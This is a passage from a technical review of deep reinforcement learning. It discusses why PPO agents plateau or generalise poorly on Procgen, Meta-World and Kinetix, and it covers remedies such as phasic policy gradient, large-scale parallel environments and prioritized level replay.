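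Their example is Ninja, a Procgen platform game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal that always lies to its right. Two levels begin with practically the same scene but different backgrounds. A PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. Moving right is the correct first action in both, but the returns differ because the agent discounts the reward over more steps in the longer level. With a discount factor of 0.999, the returns are about 9.76 and 9.51.

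The critic can't see the rest of the level, so it can only predict differences in return between levels by recognising the level, for instance by learning that a black background goes with a higher return than a blue one. If the actor and critic share layers, the actor's choices may come to depend on the background too, even though it is irrelevant in a new level.

Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored better on new ones but had larger errors in their value predictions. This fits the theory but does not prove it, since the lengths of 10,000 levels would be harder to memorise whether or not memorising hurt the actor. Evidence from one Ninja level supports the idea that critics do memorise. The value predicted by the agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line during the episode, as it would if the critic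 had memorised the level's length, while the predictions of the agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern.

Using separate networks for the actor and the critic does not solve the problem. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found that on Procgen the actor needs the features that the critic learns. Raileanu and Fergus report that full separation performed drastically worse even on the training levels, with no sign of progress in many games. The critic gets a denser signal from the returns than the actor, whose own learning signal is sparse and noisy.

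Phasic policy gradient (PPG) therefore alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, it trains separate actor and critic networks with PPO. In the auxiliary phase, it trains an extra value output on the actor's network, using all the data from the preceding policy phase, with the loss

$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V-V^{\text{target}})^2\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

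The first term teaches the actor's network useful features. The second, weighted by β, penalises any change in the policy itself.

PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO agent in nearly every Procgen game. Cobbe and colleagues also found that the actor and the critic benefit from different numbers of passes over the same data. The actor did about as well as it could with a single pass, while extra passes in the auxiliary phase kept helping up to about six. PPO has to use the same number of passes for both, and three worked best. Running the auxiliary phase too often hurt the agent, which suggests that this phase still disturbs the policy somewhat.

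PPG's two networks have about twice as many weights as PPO's one, but this does not explain PPG's success. Cobbe and colleagues built a single-network version that blocks the critic's gradient from reaching the shared layers during the policy phase, and it did almost as well. A competing explanation is that PPG's critic is better trained. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the auxiliary phase trains on many times more data than each round of the policy phase.

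Raileanu and Fergus's method, DAAC, keeps the critic separate and trains the actor's network to predict each action's advantage over the policy's usual behaviour. Moving right in Ninja should have much the same advantage in a short level as in a long one, so predicting it should depend less on memorising the level. A second version, IDAAC, adds a small network that takes the actor's features from two moments in an episode and predicts which came first. IDAAC trains the actor's network to make this prediction impossible, so that its features contain no information about how much of the level remains.

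Every method was trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps, with ten runs. The scores are averages over all 16 games, scaled so that PPO scores 100 on each set of levels.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

All three methods beat PPO on both the training levels and new ones, so sharing a network had also slowed learning. PPG learned the training levels best, but the methods that keep value predictions out of the actor's network did better on new levels, which fits Raileanu and Fergus's explanation. IDAAC's extra guessing network made almost no difference, and the gap between IDAAC and DAAC is far smaller than the variation between runs.

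Two further tests on four games support training the actor's network to predict the advantage. When it predicted the value instead, it did worse on new levels than DAAC, even though the critic was still a separate network. A single shared network that predicted both the value and the advantage also generalised worse than DAAC. Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theoretical argument for why the advantage works better. They expect the largest gains in games where the agent sees only part of the level and must reach a goal at an unknown distance.

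This form of interference cannot explain why SAC agents fail on Meta-World, since SAC already uses separate networks for the actor and the critic.

### Networks that gradually stop learning

*Plasticity loss* is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses what it learned earlier. It also differs from overfitting, since fixing plasticity loss should raise scores on both the training levels and new ones. Reinforcement learning is at risk of plasticity loss because the data keep changing. For example, an agent that learns to pass the first obstacle starts to see new parts of the level.

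Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested PPO on a small grid game about collecting jewels, on CoinRun, and on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They split training into rounds and changed the data between rounds in one of three ways:

- *Permute* shuffles the input pixels in a new way each round.
- *Window* replaces the current 100 levels with 100 new ones.
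- *Expand* adds 100 new levels to those already in use.

One experiment compared an agent that kept its weights from round to round with one that started each round from random weights. In the grid game, the agent that kept its weights did clearly worse under the permute and window changes. Under expand, it kept some benefit from its earlier training but scored worse on unseen levels than the agent that started afresh. The window and expand results are surprising because the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones, yet training on 100 levels left the network worse prepared for the next 100 than random weights did.

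Juliani and Ash compared the scores with measurements of the network. Agents lost more performance when their weights had grown larger and when they had more *dead units*. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If this happens for every image, the unit is dead. It contributes nothing, and ordinary training cannot revive it because its gradient is zero. The two measurements are related, and dead units no longer predicted the training score once Juliani and Ash accounted for the size of the weights. These are correlations, and they do not claim to have found the cause.

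Several remedies that had worked for algorithms that learn from stored experience failed with PPO. Resetting the last layer did not help under any of the three changes. *Plasticity injection*, which freezes the last layer and adds a fresh one beside it, did worse than using no remedy. The methods that worked best act on all the weights. *Shrink and perturb* scales the weights down and adds a little noise, and *regenerative regularisation* penalises large departures from their starting values. Layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs within each layer, restored the training score, but it consistently restored the score on new levels only when combined with one of those two methods.

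These experiments show that PPO networks can lose plasticity when their levels change, but not that this loss causes the plateaus of agents trained on a fixed set of 1,000 levels. The expand condition is closer to training schemes that add objects gradually, such as the one Wan and colleagues used for their robot hand. Their scheme worked very well, so plasticity loss doesn't necessarily ruin such training.

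Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, saw a more dramatic version of this when they trained one network on eight Atari games at once. Their network is a *world model*, which predicts what will happen in the game so that the agent can plan ahead. Its performance improved steadily in *Pong*, but in *Seaquest* and *Chopper Command* it improved at first and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the share of nearly inactive units and the size of the network's internal signals rose sharply.

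Pu and colleagues think the problem came from the simpler games, whose gradients overwhelmed those of the harder ones. Telling the network which game it was playing sped up early learning on the simple games but did not prevent the loss of plasticity, so difficulty telling the games apart was not the main problem. The most effective change was a *mixture of experts*, which replaces part of the network with several parallel sub-networks and sends each input through only a few of them. With it, one network performed as well as separate agents on 26 Atari games. These results link conflict and plasticity loss, but the experiment does not show which came first.

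Nobody has clearly identified what causes plasticity loss, according to Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They study PPO agents that draw each robot movement from a bell curve, and connect plasticity loss with the width of that curve. The width could plausibly matter because halving it doubles the typical gradient with respect to the curve's centre.

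### The critic as the main trouble spot

*Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* introduces MTBench, a benchmark that allows a direct comparison of several remedies. It includes Meta-World's 50 tasks, rebuilt on a simulator that runs thousands of copies at once on a graphics card. The rebuilt version uses a different robot arm, and its rewards are retuned so that each task can be learned individually. Its success rates are therefore not comparable with those on the original Meta-World.

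The choice of base algorithm mattered more than any of the multi-task remedies. PPO ended with a far higher success rate than SAC and processed 200 million steps on ten tasks in about 22 minutes, while SAC took about 12 hours. SAC relies on many updates per new step of experience, and thousands of simulators produce data much faster than SAC can use it.

The researchers measured the angles between the gradients of different tasks and found conflict in the critic but no similar conflict in the actor. To test whether the critic was limiting the agent's performance, they removed it. PPO normally collects short stretches of experience and uses the critic to estimate the later rewards. If each stretch lasts until the end of the episode, the agent can use the actual return instead. The resulting algorithm is a form of *GRPO*, a variant of PPO that other researchers developed for language models.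 The table shows success rates on the 50 tasks after a billion steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | What it changes | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Nothing | 63.3 |
| PPO with PCGrad | Removes conflicting parts of gradients | 59.7 |
| PPO with CAGrad | Combines gradients in a way that limits conflict | 67.7 |
| PPO with FAMO | Adjusts how much each task counts | 74.5 |
| PPO with multiple heads | Gives each task its own output layer | 74.0 |
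| GRPO | Removes the critic | 74.5 |
| MOORE with multiple heads | Adds several sub-networks and separate outputs | 79.5 |

Removing the critic raised the success rate by 11 points, as much as the best method for adjusting gradients. The researchers conclude that multi-task agents struggle mainly with estimating value, and that resolving gradient conflict consistently improves performance. Their figures do not support the second conclusion well. PCGrad, the method aimed most directly at conflict, scored slightly below plain PPO, although their uncertainty ranges overlap. FAMO, which changes only the weight of each task, did much better. This suggests that unequal influence between tasks does more harm in MT50 than opposing gradients, which fits both PopArt's success and Kurin and colleagues' account of PCGrad.

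Removing the critic eliminates conflict between tasks within it, but also the bias that any inaccurate critic introduces, even with a single task, so either could explain the benefit. Returns from whole episodes vary a lot by chance, so the approach depends on the enormous batches that thousands of simulators provide.

With ten tasks, there was little interference to remove. Plain PPO already succeeded about 87% of the time, and none of the more elaborate network designs beat it. In a second set of MTBench tasks, a four-legged robot crossed 20 kinds of terrain and was rewarded only for progress towards the next waypoint. The three gradient methods improved on PPO by at most about 1.5 percentage points in these tasks. The researchers think that Meta-World's frequent, detailed rewards make the critic harder to train, because their size and distribution differ from task to task.

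*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), a paper on language models, offers a reason for the lack of conflict in the actor. It compares training on several tasks by GRPO with training on correct example answers. GRPO scores several of the model's own answers to a question relative to one another, so the parts of the gradient that all the answers share largely cancel. The remaining differences are smaller and overlap less between tasks, so the analysis predicts much less interference than with example answers. It has not been applied to robots, but an actor that learns from advantages is trained with the same kind of relative scoring.

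The levels of a Procgen game share one set of rewards, so balancing the tasks should matter less than in Meta-World. But the agent learns from images, often with one network for both the actor and the critic, and the gains from PPG and DAAC suggest that separating these two roles is the more useful remedy.

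## Are some plateaus caused by updates that are too large and too noisy?

Most remedies for interference change the network or the weight given to each task. But the network may be sound, and learning may plateau because each round changes the policy too much based on too little data. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues argue this for PPO in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026). They treat each round, in which PPO collects a batch of data and learns from it, as a single step of noisy optimisation.

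### The clipped objective

In each round, many parallel copies of the environment run for a fixed number of steps. PPO splits the pooled data into *minibatches* and changes the weights a little after each one. As the policy changes, the data become a worse guide to what it would now experience, so PPO limits the change by maximising a *clipped objective*:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t\hat A_t,\;\text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

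Here π_old is the policy that collected the data, *r*_*t* is the recorded action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under π_old, and *Â*_*t* is the action's estimated advantage. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range.

Suppose that ε is 0.2, the old policy jumped with probability 0.4, and jumping turned out 2 points better than the critic predicted. The objective rises until the probability of jumping reaches 0.48, where the ratio is 1.2. Beyond that it stays at 2.4, so making the jump still more likely doesn't increase it. If jumping had turned out 2 points worse, lowering its probability would increase the objective only until the probability reached 0.32.

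Clipping limits the policy's movement only loosely. It removes the incentive to push the ratio further only once the ratio has passed the limit, and a single large weight update can carry the ratio far beyond it, so the distance the policy moves in a round depends on more than ε.

### What sets the step size and the noise

Beukman and colleagues compare PPO with a simple problem: finding the 50 numbers whose squares have the smallest sum. The answer is 50 zeros. Gradient descent moves the numbers a little way down the slope at each step, but random noise distorts every measurement of the slope. The noise hardly matters far from the answer, where the slope is steep, but close to the answer it outweighs the slope, so the numbers jump around without settling.

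If η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the noise in each number, the average squared distance from the answer levels off at

$$\frac{50\,\eta\,\sigma^2}{4(1-\eta)}$$

With σ = 3/√50, as in the comparison, a learning rate of 0.1 leaves the numbers at a typical distance of 0.5. A rate of 0.01 reduces this to about 0.15, but each step then covers only 2% of the remaining distance instead of 20%. Averaging four times as much data into each measurement halves σ and therefore the final distance.

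In PPO, the equivalent of a step is the change in the policy over one round of data collection and training. The noise is the difference between the batch collected in that round and what the policy would experience on average. More parallel copies of the environment or longer stretches of play reduce the noise, while the clipping range ε and the number of passes over the data affect the size of the step.

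The age of the reference policy also affects the step. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, noticed that PPO uses π_old both to correct for an older policy having chosen the recorded actions and as the reference from which the new policy may not stray too far. They separated the two uses by taking a running average of recent weights as the reference. In a test on Procgen, they made PPO learn from data that was several rounds old. With a recent reference policy, performance barely fell until the data was about eight rounds, or 500,000 steps, out of date. The speed of learning depended on the age of the reference policy, whether or not that policy had collected the data.

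An older reference policy restricts changes to the current policy more. Ordinary PPO replaces its reference once per round, so using more minibatches per round makes the reference older on average. With 256 minibatches and eight passes, PPO replaces the reference every 2,048 weight updates, so its average age is 1,024 updates.

| Change to PPO | Effect on the step | Effect on the noise |
|---|---|---|
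| Smaller ε | Smaller | None |
| Older reference policy | Smaller | None |
| Fewer passes over the data | Smaller | None |
| More parallel copies, same minibatch size | Smaller for the amount of experience collected | Lower |

### Tests on 512 robot bodies

To test this explanation, Beukman and colleagues generated 512 two-dimensional robots, each with a different body, and trained one policy to move all of them to a goal. They scored it on the same 512 bodies, so a low success rate meant the agent had failed to learn its training variations. They mostly varied the age of the reference policy, because very loose clipping made training unstable.

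When the reference policy was too recent, agents improved quickly and then stalled. Their gradients and policy changes stayed large after their success rate stopped rising. An agent that had settled on a mediocre policy would make small changes, so these agents were more likely jumping around a better policy, just as the 50 numbers jumped around zero.

The researchers then continued training stalled agents with an older reference policy. The agents started improving at once and eventually matched agents that had used the older reference from the start. Switching good agents to a younger reference made them fall to the lower plateau. The stalled networks were evidently still able to learn and large enough to represent a better policy, so plasticity loss is an unlikely cause of these plateaus.

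Lowering the learning rate may not be enough to keep the policy from changing too much. It shrinks each change to the weights, but the many changes within a round can still add up to a large change in the policy. Beukman and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each reference age, with and without gradually lowering it to zero. About the same learning rate was best at every age, and when the average age was only eight minibatches, no learning rate brought the agent close to the results with a well-chosen age.

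More passes over the data also caused earlier plateaus, especially when the reference was young. Larger batches made agents much less sensitive to loose clipping or a young reference, but the comparison was made after equal numbers of rounds, so agents with larger batches had also seen more data. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* similarly found that doubling the number of parallel copies fully offset the harm from doubling the passes to eight. It also found that, for a fixed amount of data, many copies playing short stretches did better than a few copies playing long ones.

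### The data-to-divergence ratio

Beukman and colleagues combine step size and noise into the *data-to-divergence ratio*:

$$\text{DDR}=\frac{\text{environment steps collected in the round}}{\text{KL divergence from the policy that collected them}}$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old ones. For example, 2,048 copies that each play 256 steps collect 524,288 steps. The ratio of steps to divergence is then about 52 million if the policy moves by a divergence of 0.01, and about 10 million if it moves by 0.05.

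On the 512 bodies, agents did badly when the ratio was very low or very high. Those with a low ratio plateaued early and gained little from extra training. Those with a high ratio kept improving, but too slowly to reach their best performance within the budget. The best ratio rose with the amount of training, so a setting that looks best in a short run can cause a plateau in a long one. The paper does not give a value that works everywhere, and each ratio is an average over a finished run, so the ratio is more useful for diagnosis than for choosing settings in advance.

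The best ratio may also change within a run. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, Park (2026) measured how often an agent's preferred action changed between updates in ten Atari games. As training went on, the preferred action changed less often and the gradient became noisier. Park's method therefore starts with small batches and enlarges them as the agent's behaviour settles, which improved scores. The algorithm estimates the return of each action and has no separate policy, so the result supports the general idea but does not test PPO.

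### A recipe for using more parallel copies

More copies produce more data per round, which PPO can split into more minibatches or larger ones. Beukman and colleagues got the most reliable results by adding minibatches while keeping the minibatch size and learning rate fixed, so doubling the number of copies doubles the number of weight updates per round.

Beukman and colleagues tried this on simulated robot hands. Singla, Agarwal and Pathak (2024), in *SAPG*, had found that PPO stopped benefiting from additional copies of the environment there, using 24,576 copies and minibatches of 98,304 steps. Beukman and colleagues changed only the minibatch size, to the usual 16,384. PPO then did significantly better and came closer to the performance of SAPG, a more complicated method that trains several policies and combines their data. SAPG also improved. The large minibatches had therefore caused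 some of PPO's apparent inability to use more copies.

### Kinetix, from ten billion steps to a trillion

The largest test used *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), which generates two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. In every level, the agent controls the motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. It earns 1 point for success and loses 1 point for touching red. It also gets a small reward at each step, proportional to how much closer the green shape has moved to the blue one.

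Levels are small, medium or large, depending on how many parts they contain. The agent receives the position, speed and other properties of every part, so it can see everything that matters. In the original experiments, agents trained for 5 billion steps and progressed slowly and unevenly on large levels. Matthews and colleagues suspected that many large random levels were impossible, which would leave less useful practice for the agent.

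Beukman and colleagues trained that standard set-up, with its 2,048 parallel copies, for longer. Performance plateaued after less than ten billion steps and then began to fall. With 1,048,576 copies, 512 times as many, performance kept rising up to a trillion steps. The score was the success rate on a fixed sample of levels from the training distribution, averaged over three runs. The gain was largest on large levels, while about 65,000 copies seemed to be enough on small ones. Results on the hand-made levels were noisier but followed the same trend. Impossible levels therefore cannot explain all of the earlier difficulty.

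With a million copies, one round contains about 268 million steps, so a trillion steps take about 3,700 rounds. The standard set-up would need about 1.9 million rounds.

The full run used 128 GPUs, with 8,192 copies on each. Beukman and colleagues' recipe required 512 times as many minibatches, but that would have been too slow and the existing code did not allow it. They instead used 32 times as many, each 16 times larger, and multiplied the learning rate by 4. The factor of 4 follows a rule for Adam, the optimiser PPO normally uses, that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the minibatch size. Using eight times as many minibatches gave slightly better results per step but took much longer.

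The large run also searched through and stored more levels than the standard one, though both used a method that favours levels the agent solves about half the time. With 8,192 copies, searching and storing more levels did not prevent the plateau. Using an older reference policy delayed it, as one would expect if the step was too large. A learning rate five times lower also avoided the early plateau, which it had not done in the tests with 512 bodies. But with only 8,192 copies, training was too slow to reach very large numbers of steps in a reasonable time.

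The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of more data from the effect of more varied data. Nearly every copy in Kinetix plays a different level, so a million copies also give the agent a much broader sample of levels in each round. This variety could explain part of the benefit for a generalist.

Beukman and colleagues studied only tasks with dense rewards, where slightly better behaviour usually earns slightly more reward. In a task where the agent almost never finds a reward, a larger batch may contain only failures. The approach also needs a lot of computing resources. One copy can stand in for many by storing its experience before learning from it, but this takes more memory and time. Kinetix also left a lot of room for improvement, and the researchers have only preliminary results elsewhere.

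### A rival explanation for stalled agents in Kinetix

Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, found signs of deterioration in agents trained on Kinetix for 2 billion steps. On large levels, where performance was worst, the weights grew most and the network's features became less varied. The critic also got worse at ranking situations by their future return.

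They tested remedies that didn't add parallel copies or change the rule for choosing levels. The two most consistent were *weight clipping*, which keeps every weight within a fixed range, and a critic that predicts a probability for each of many ranges of return instead of a single number. Weight clipping helped a lot on large levels, where the new critic alone helped only modestly. Using both raised scores on all three level sizes.

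The two explanations seem to conflict. Beukman and colleagues found large changes to the policy in stalled agents, while Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that changes to the weights became small relative to the weights' size. Both can be true, since a small relative change to the weights can still change an agent's behaviour considerably. The experiments also used different ways of choosing levels and very different amounts of training.

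Neither study rules out the other's explanation. Weight clipping might work partly by changing how far the policy moves in each round. Measuring the data-to-divergence ratio with and without clipping could test this. Obando-Ceron and colleagues say their results do not establish that weight growth directly causes poor performance.

### When every copy is at the same point in the episode

Even a very large batch can be unrepresentative if all the copies are at the same stage of their episodes. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, identified this problem in robot simulators, where episodes may last 100 steps but each round covers only eight. If all copies start together, the first round contains only steps 1 to 8, the second steps 9 to 16, and so on until the episodes end and every copy starts again. The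 agent may learn to reach for a cube in one round, then partly forget how while learning to stack it in later rounds.

Their remedy, *staggered resets*, divides the copies into groups and starts each group at a different point in the episode. Before training, the first group waits at step 0, the second plays 8 steps, the third 16, and so on. Every round then includes all stages of the task. The learning algorithm does not change.

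The table shows how the number of steps per round affected learning on StackCube, a ManiSkill3 task in which a robot stacks one cube on another. Each value is an average over three runs.

| Steps per copy in each round | Final reward, all start together | Final reward, staggered | Million steps to 75% success, all start together | Million steps to 75% success, staggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.70 | Not reached | Not reached |
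| 8 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 35.8 | 16.2 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 18.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 24.1 | 23.2 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 49.6 | 49.6 |

Staggering helped greatly in very short rounds but made little difference in longer ones. A 100-step round already covers a whole episode. Short rounds are still attractive because they allow more frequent updates, and the fastest staggered runs needed only a third as many steps as runs with full-episode rounds.

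Staggering also made extra copies more useful. On StackCube without staggering, adding copies beyond about 1,024 did not help PPO reach 70% success any faster. With staggering, PPO kept getting faster past 6,000 copies. More copies reduce the random error in a batch, but they don't add the stages of the task that the batch leaves out.

On a humanoid walking task, the two methods did about equally well. Robots that fall at unpredictable moments restart at different times, so the copies drift out of step even without deliberate staggering. In toy tasks, staggering helped most when episodes were long and always began in the same state.

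*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) points out a remaining bias. The current policy produces every action in a staggered batch, but earlier policies determined the starting state of each stretch that begins partway through an episode. If the robot used to arrive at the cube from the left and now arrives from the right, the batch still contains starting positions on the left. The paper studies robots that must keep the total cost of an episode, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. It estimates this total by adding up costs from stretches at different stages of the episode, giving more weight to starting states that the current policy would be likely to reach. This made training much faster than in smaller set-ups, with comparable performance.

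### Does this explain the generalist's plateau of 2022?

Noisy updates are a plausible cause of the plateau in Jia and colleagues' Procgen generalist, but this is an inference from their settings, because they did not measure how far the policy moved in each round. They used 64 parallel copies that each played 256 steps, or 16,384 steps per round. Hilton and colleagues used four times as many steps per round on Procgen and minibatches eight times larger, with the same learning rate and the same ε. By the square-root rule, Jia and colleagues' learning rate should have been almost three times lower to suit their smaller minibatches.

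A small batch doesn't have to cause a plateau if the step is small enough. Hilton and colleagues reduced the number of environment copies in PPG from 256 to one and adjusted the learning rate, the reference policy and a few other settings to match. The average normalised return on Procgen differed by only 0.052 between the largest and smallest batches.

The generalist did worse than the specialists trained on 4 or 16 levels, but the difference in copies can't explain why. Those specialists used only 16 copies, while the generalist used 64, so their noisier batches should have made them more likely to plateau. Their better results seem at first to count against the noise explanation.

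However, the number of levels may matter more than the number of copies. With 16 copies and four levels, a specialist collects about 1,024 steps per level in each round. The generalist collects about 64 per level, and some levels may not appear in a given round. Its updates could be noisier than a specialist's even though its batch is four times larger. The specialists' runs were also much shorter, and short runs tolerate larger updates. Nobody has measured the noise in either kind of agent's updates.

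Jia and colleagues' better results with PPG are also consistent with this explanation, because PPG trains the policy with only one pass over each batch, which should make policy updates smaller. But PPG also trains the critic differently, so the number of passes may not be the reason for the better results.

Large batches clearly do not remove every difficulty. In MTBench, PPO used thousands of simulators but still failed more than a third of its attempts at Meta-World's 50 tasks. Staggered resets are probably of little use in Procgen, where each round of data collection lasts 256 steps and players die or finish at different times.

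A direct test would start from the generalist's weights at its plateau on 1,024 BigFish levels and continue training in several ways:

1. with the original settings
2. with the original 64 copies but an older reference policy or a smaller ε
3. with 1,024 copies, the same minibatch size and the same learning rate
4. with specialists and their demonstrations, as Jia and colleagues did

The runs would also need to record the return on each level and the change in the policy per round. If the second or third kind of run improved from the generalist's 24.6 to about 31, the score reached with the specialists' demonstrations, oversized and noisy updates would be enough to explain the plateau. If only the third did, the more likely cause would be too few levels in each batch. If neither improved but the fourth did, forgetting or an ignored signal would be a better explanation.

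The second kind of run needs no extra data per round. The third would need more steps in total, since a round with 1,024 copies uses 16 times as many. At the speed Cobbe and colleagues reported for Procgen, a billion steps would take about 120 GPU-hours per game.

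## Does it help to choose which levels the agent practises on?

Jia and colleagues' BigFish generalist was doing well on most of its levels when it plateaued, yet it kept practising on all of them equally often. Much of that practice probably taught it little. Suppose an agent plays three levels 100 times each and solves them in 2%, 50% and 90% of attempts. It solves the hardest level about twice, so it has almost no successes to learn from. It fails the easiest about ten times, so it has little left to correct. The middle level gives it plenty of successes and failures to compare.

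A *curriculum* is a rule for choosing which levels the agent practises on next. Procgen's seeds have no difficulty labels, and the most useful level changes as the agent improves, so the rule has to be based on the agent's own results.

### Prioritized Level Replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) proposed such a rule in *Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR). It requires only that the program can load a level again from its seed. After each episode, PLR scores the level by how wrong the critic was. The critic's error at one step is

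$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

If the critic predicted a return of 6 before a step without reward and 8 after it, the error is about 2. The score of the level is

$$S=\frac{|A_0|+|A_1|+\dots+|A_T|}{T},\qquad A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

Here *A*_*t* is the sum of the errors from step *t* to the end of the episode, with later errors given less weight (λ is 0.95). The score is the average absolute value of *A*_*t* over the episode, so an unexpectedly bad outcome counts as much as an unexpectedly good one.

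If the agent always fails or always solves a level, the critic learns to predict that result and is rarely wrong. Its errors should be largest on levels at the limit of the agent's ability, where results keep changing.

PLR then ranks the levels by score and gives each one a probability that depends only on its rank:

$$P_S(i)=\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j(1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}}$$

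In the Procgen experiments β was 0.1, so the second-ranked level had (1/2)^10, or about a thousandth, of the top level's weight. A level should not stay at the top for long, because PLR scores it again after each episode and the critic's errors shrink with practice. Jiang and colleagues report that always choosing the top level tended to do worse, although the two rules are nearly the same at this setting.

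Scores also go out of date. A level that was hopeless for the agent a million steps ago may be ideal now, but its old score will not show this until the agent plays it again. PLR therefore reserves a share ρ of its choices for levels that the agent has not played recently, in proportion to the number of episodes since their last turn. With ρ = 0.1, three levels might get these shares:

| Level | Score | Share by rank | Episodes since last played | Share by staleness | Final share |
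|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 99.9% | 5 | 5% | 90.4% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1% | 20 | 20% | 2.1% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.002% | 75 | 75% | 7.5% |

Level C has the lowest score but gets more practice than B because its score is the oldest.

On Procgen's easy protocol, with 200 training levels and ten runs per game, PLR's average return on new levels was 128% of uniform sampling's. The improvement was statistically significant in ten of the 16 games. Using only PLR's scores, or only its staleness rule, did considerably worse than uniform sampling. UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the training images, reached 130% alone and 176% when combined with PLR.

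The researchers tested whether PLR moves from easy to hard levels in MiniGrid, a grid world of rooms, keys and locked doors. They knew each level's difficulty but did not give it to PLR. PLR's sampling probabilities shifted towards harder levels as training went on. In the hardest set, agents that practised on 6,000 levels with PLR scored higher on new levels than agents that practised on levels drawn uniformly from about four billion. Each MiniGrid result comes from only three runs.

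### Better learning or better transfer?

In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) repeated the Procgen comparison with five runs per game and reported scores on both training levels and new ones. The last row averages all 16 games, scaled so that uniform sampling scores 100 on new levels.

| Game | Training levels, uniform | Training levels, PLR | New levels, uniform | New levels, PLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
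| BigFish | 10.5 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 11.5 |
| Leaper | 4.4 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Plunder | 5.7 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Maze | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Heist | 8.0 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| StarPilot | 31.8 | 27.6 | 26.5 | 26.9 |
| All 16 games | 153 | 170 | 100 | 130 |

PLR improved both learning and transfer, but it improved transfer more. The average score rose by 17 points on the training levels and by 30 on new ones. Leaper had no gap between training and new levels, so its whole gain came from learning the game better. In BigFish, most of the gain came from better transfer. Maze and Heist hardly changed, and their scores on new levels stayed close to those of a blind agent. In StarPilot, the gap shrank only because the agent did worse on its training levels.

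### The risk of narrowing the training levels

Concentrating practice on a few levels could lead the agent to memorise them. Jiang and colleagues warned that training can get stuck on a handful of levels if their scores do not fall as the agent replays them.

Garcin and colleagues tested whether PLR agents memorise more than agents trained with uniform sampling. They trained a simple classifier to guess, from an agent's internal features, which of the 200 training levels it was playing. The classifier was right 49% of the time for agents trained with uniform sampling and 35% for PLR agents, against 0.5% for random guessing. The PLR agents' features therefore contained less information about which level they were playing.

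Their explanation builds on Raileanu and Fergus's point that a critic which shares a network with the actor learns to recognise levels in order to predict their returns. A very small error on a level is therefore a warning that the shared features have started to identify it, and PLR then stops choosing that level. An existing theorem connects this to the generalisation gap:

$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(L;\pi)}$$

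Here |*L*| is the number of training levels, *D* reflects the range of possible returns, and *I* measures how much the agent's actions reveal about which level it is in.

The bound limits the gap between scores on training levels and new ones, but it doesn't ensure that either score is high. When the researchers chose levels directly by how hard they were to identify, the classifier's accuracy fell to 19% and the gap was the smallest of any method. The average scores also fell, to 113 on the training levels and 97 on new ones, both lower than with uniform sampling.

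The more serious objection is *distributional shift*, where the agent practises on a mix of levels that does not represent the ones it will face. In Miner, agents that sampled their training levels uniformly scored higher on new levels when they had more levels to train on. With PLR, extra levels narrowed the gap between training and test scores only by lowering the training score. The PLR agents did as well as the uniformly trained agents on the mix that PLR picked, but worse on an even mix of the same training levels.

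Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe an extreme form of this problem, which they call *over-generalisation*, in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*. The agent learns to solve levels that conflict with the intended task and does worse on the intended levels. The risk is greater when the curriculum also generates new levels.

### Sampling by success rate

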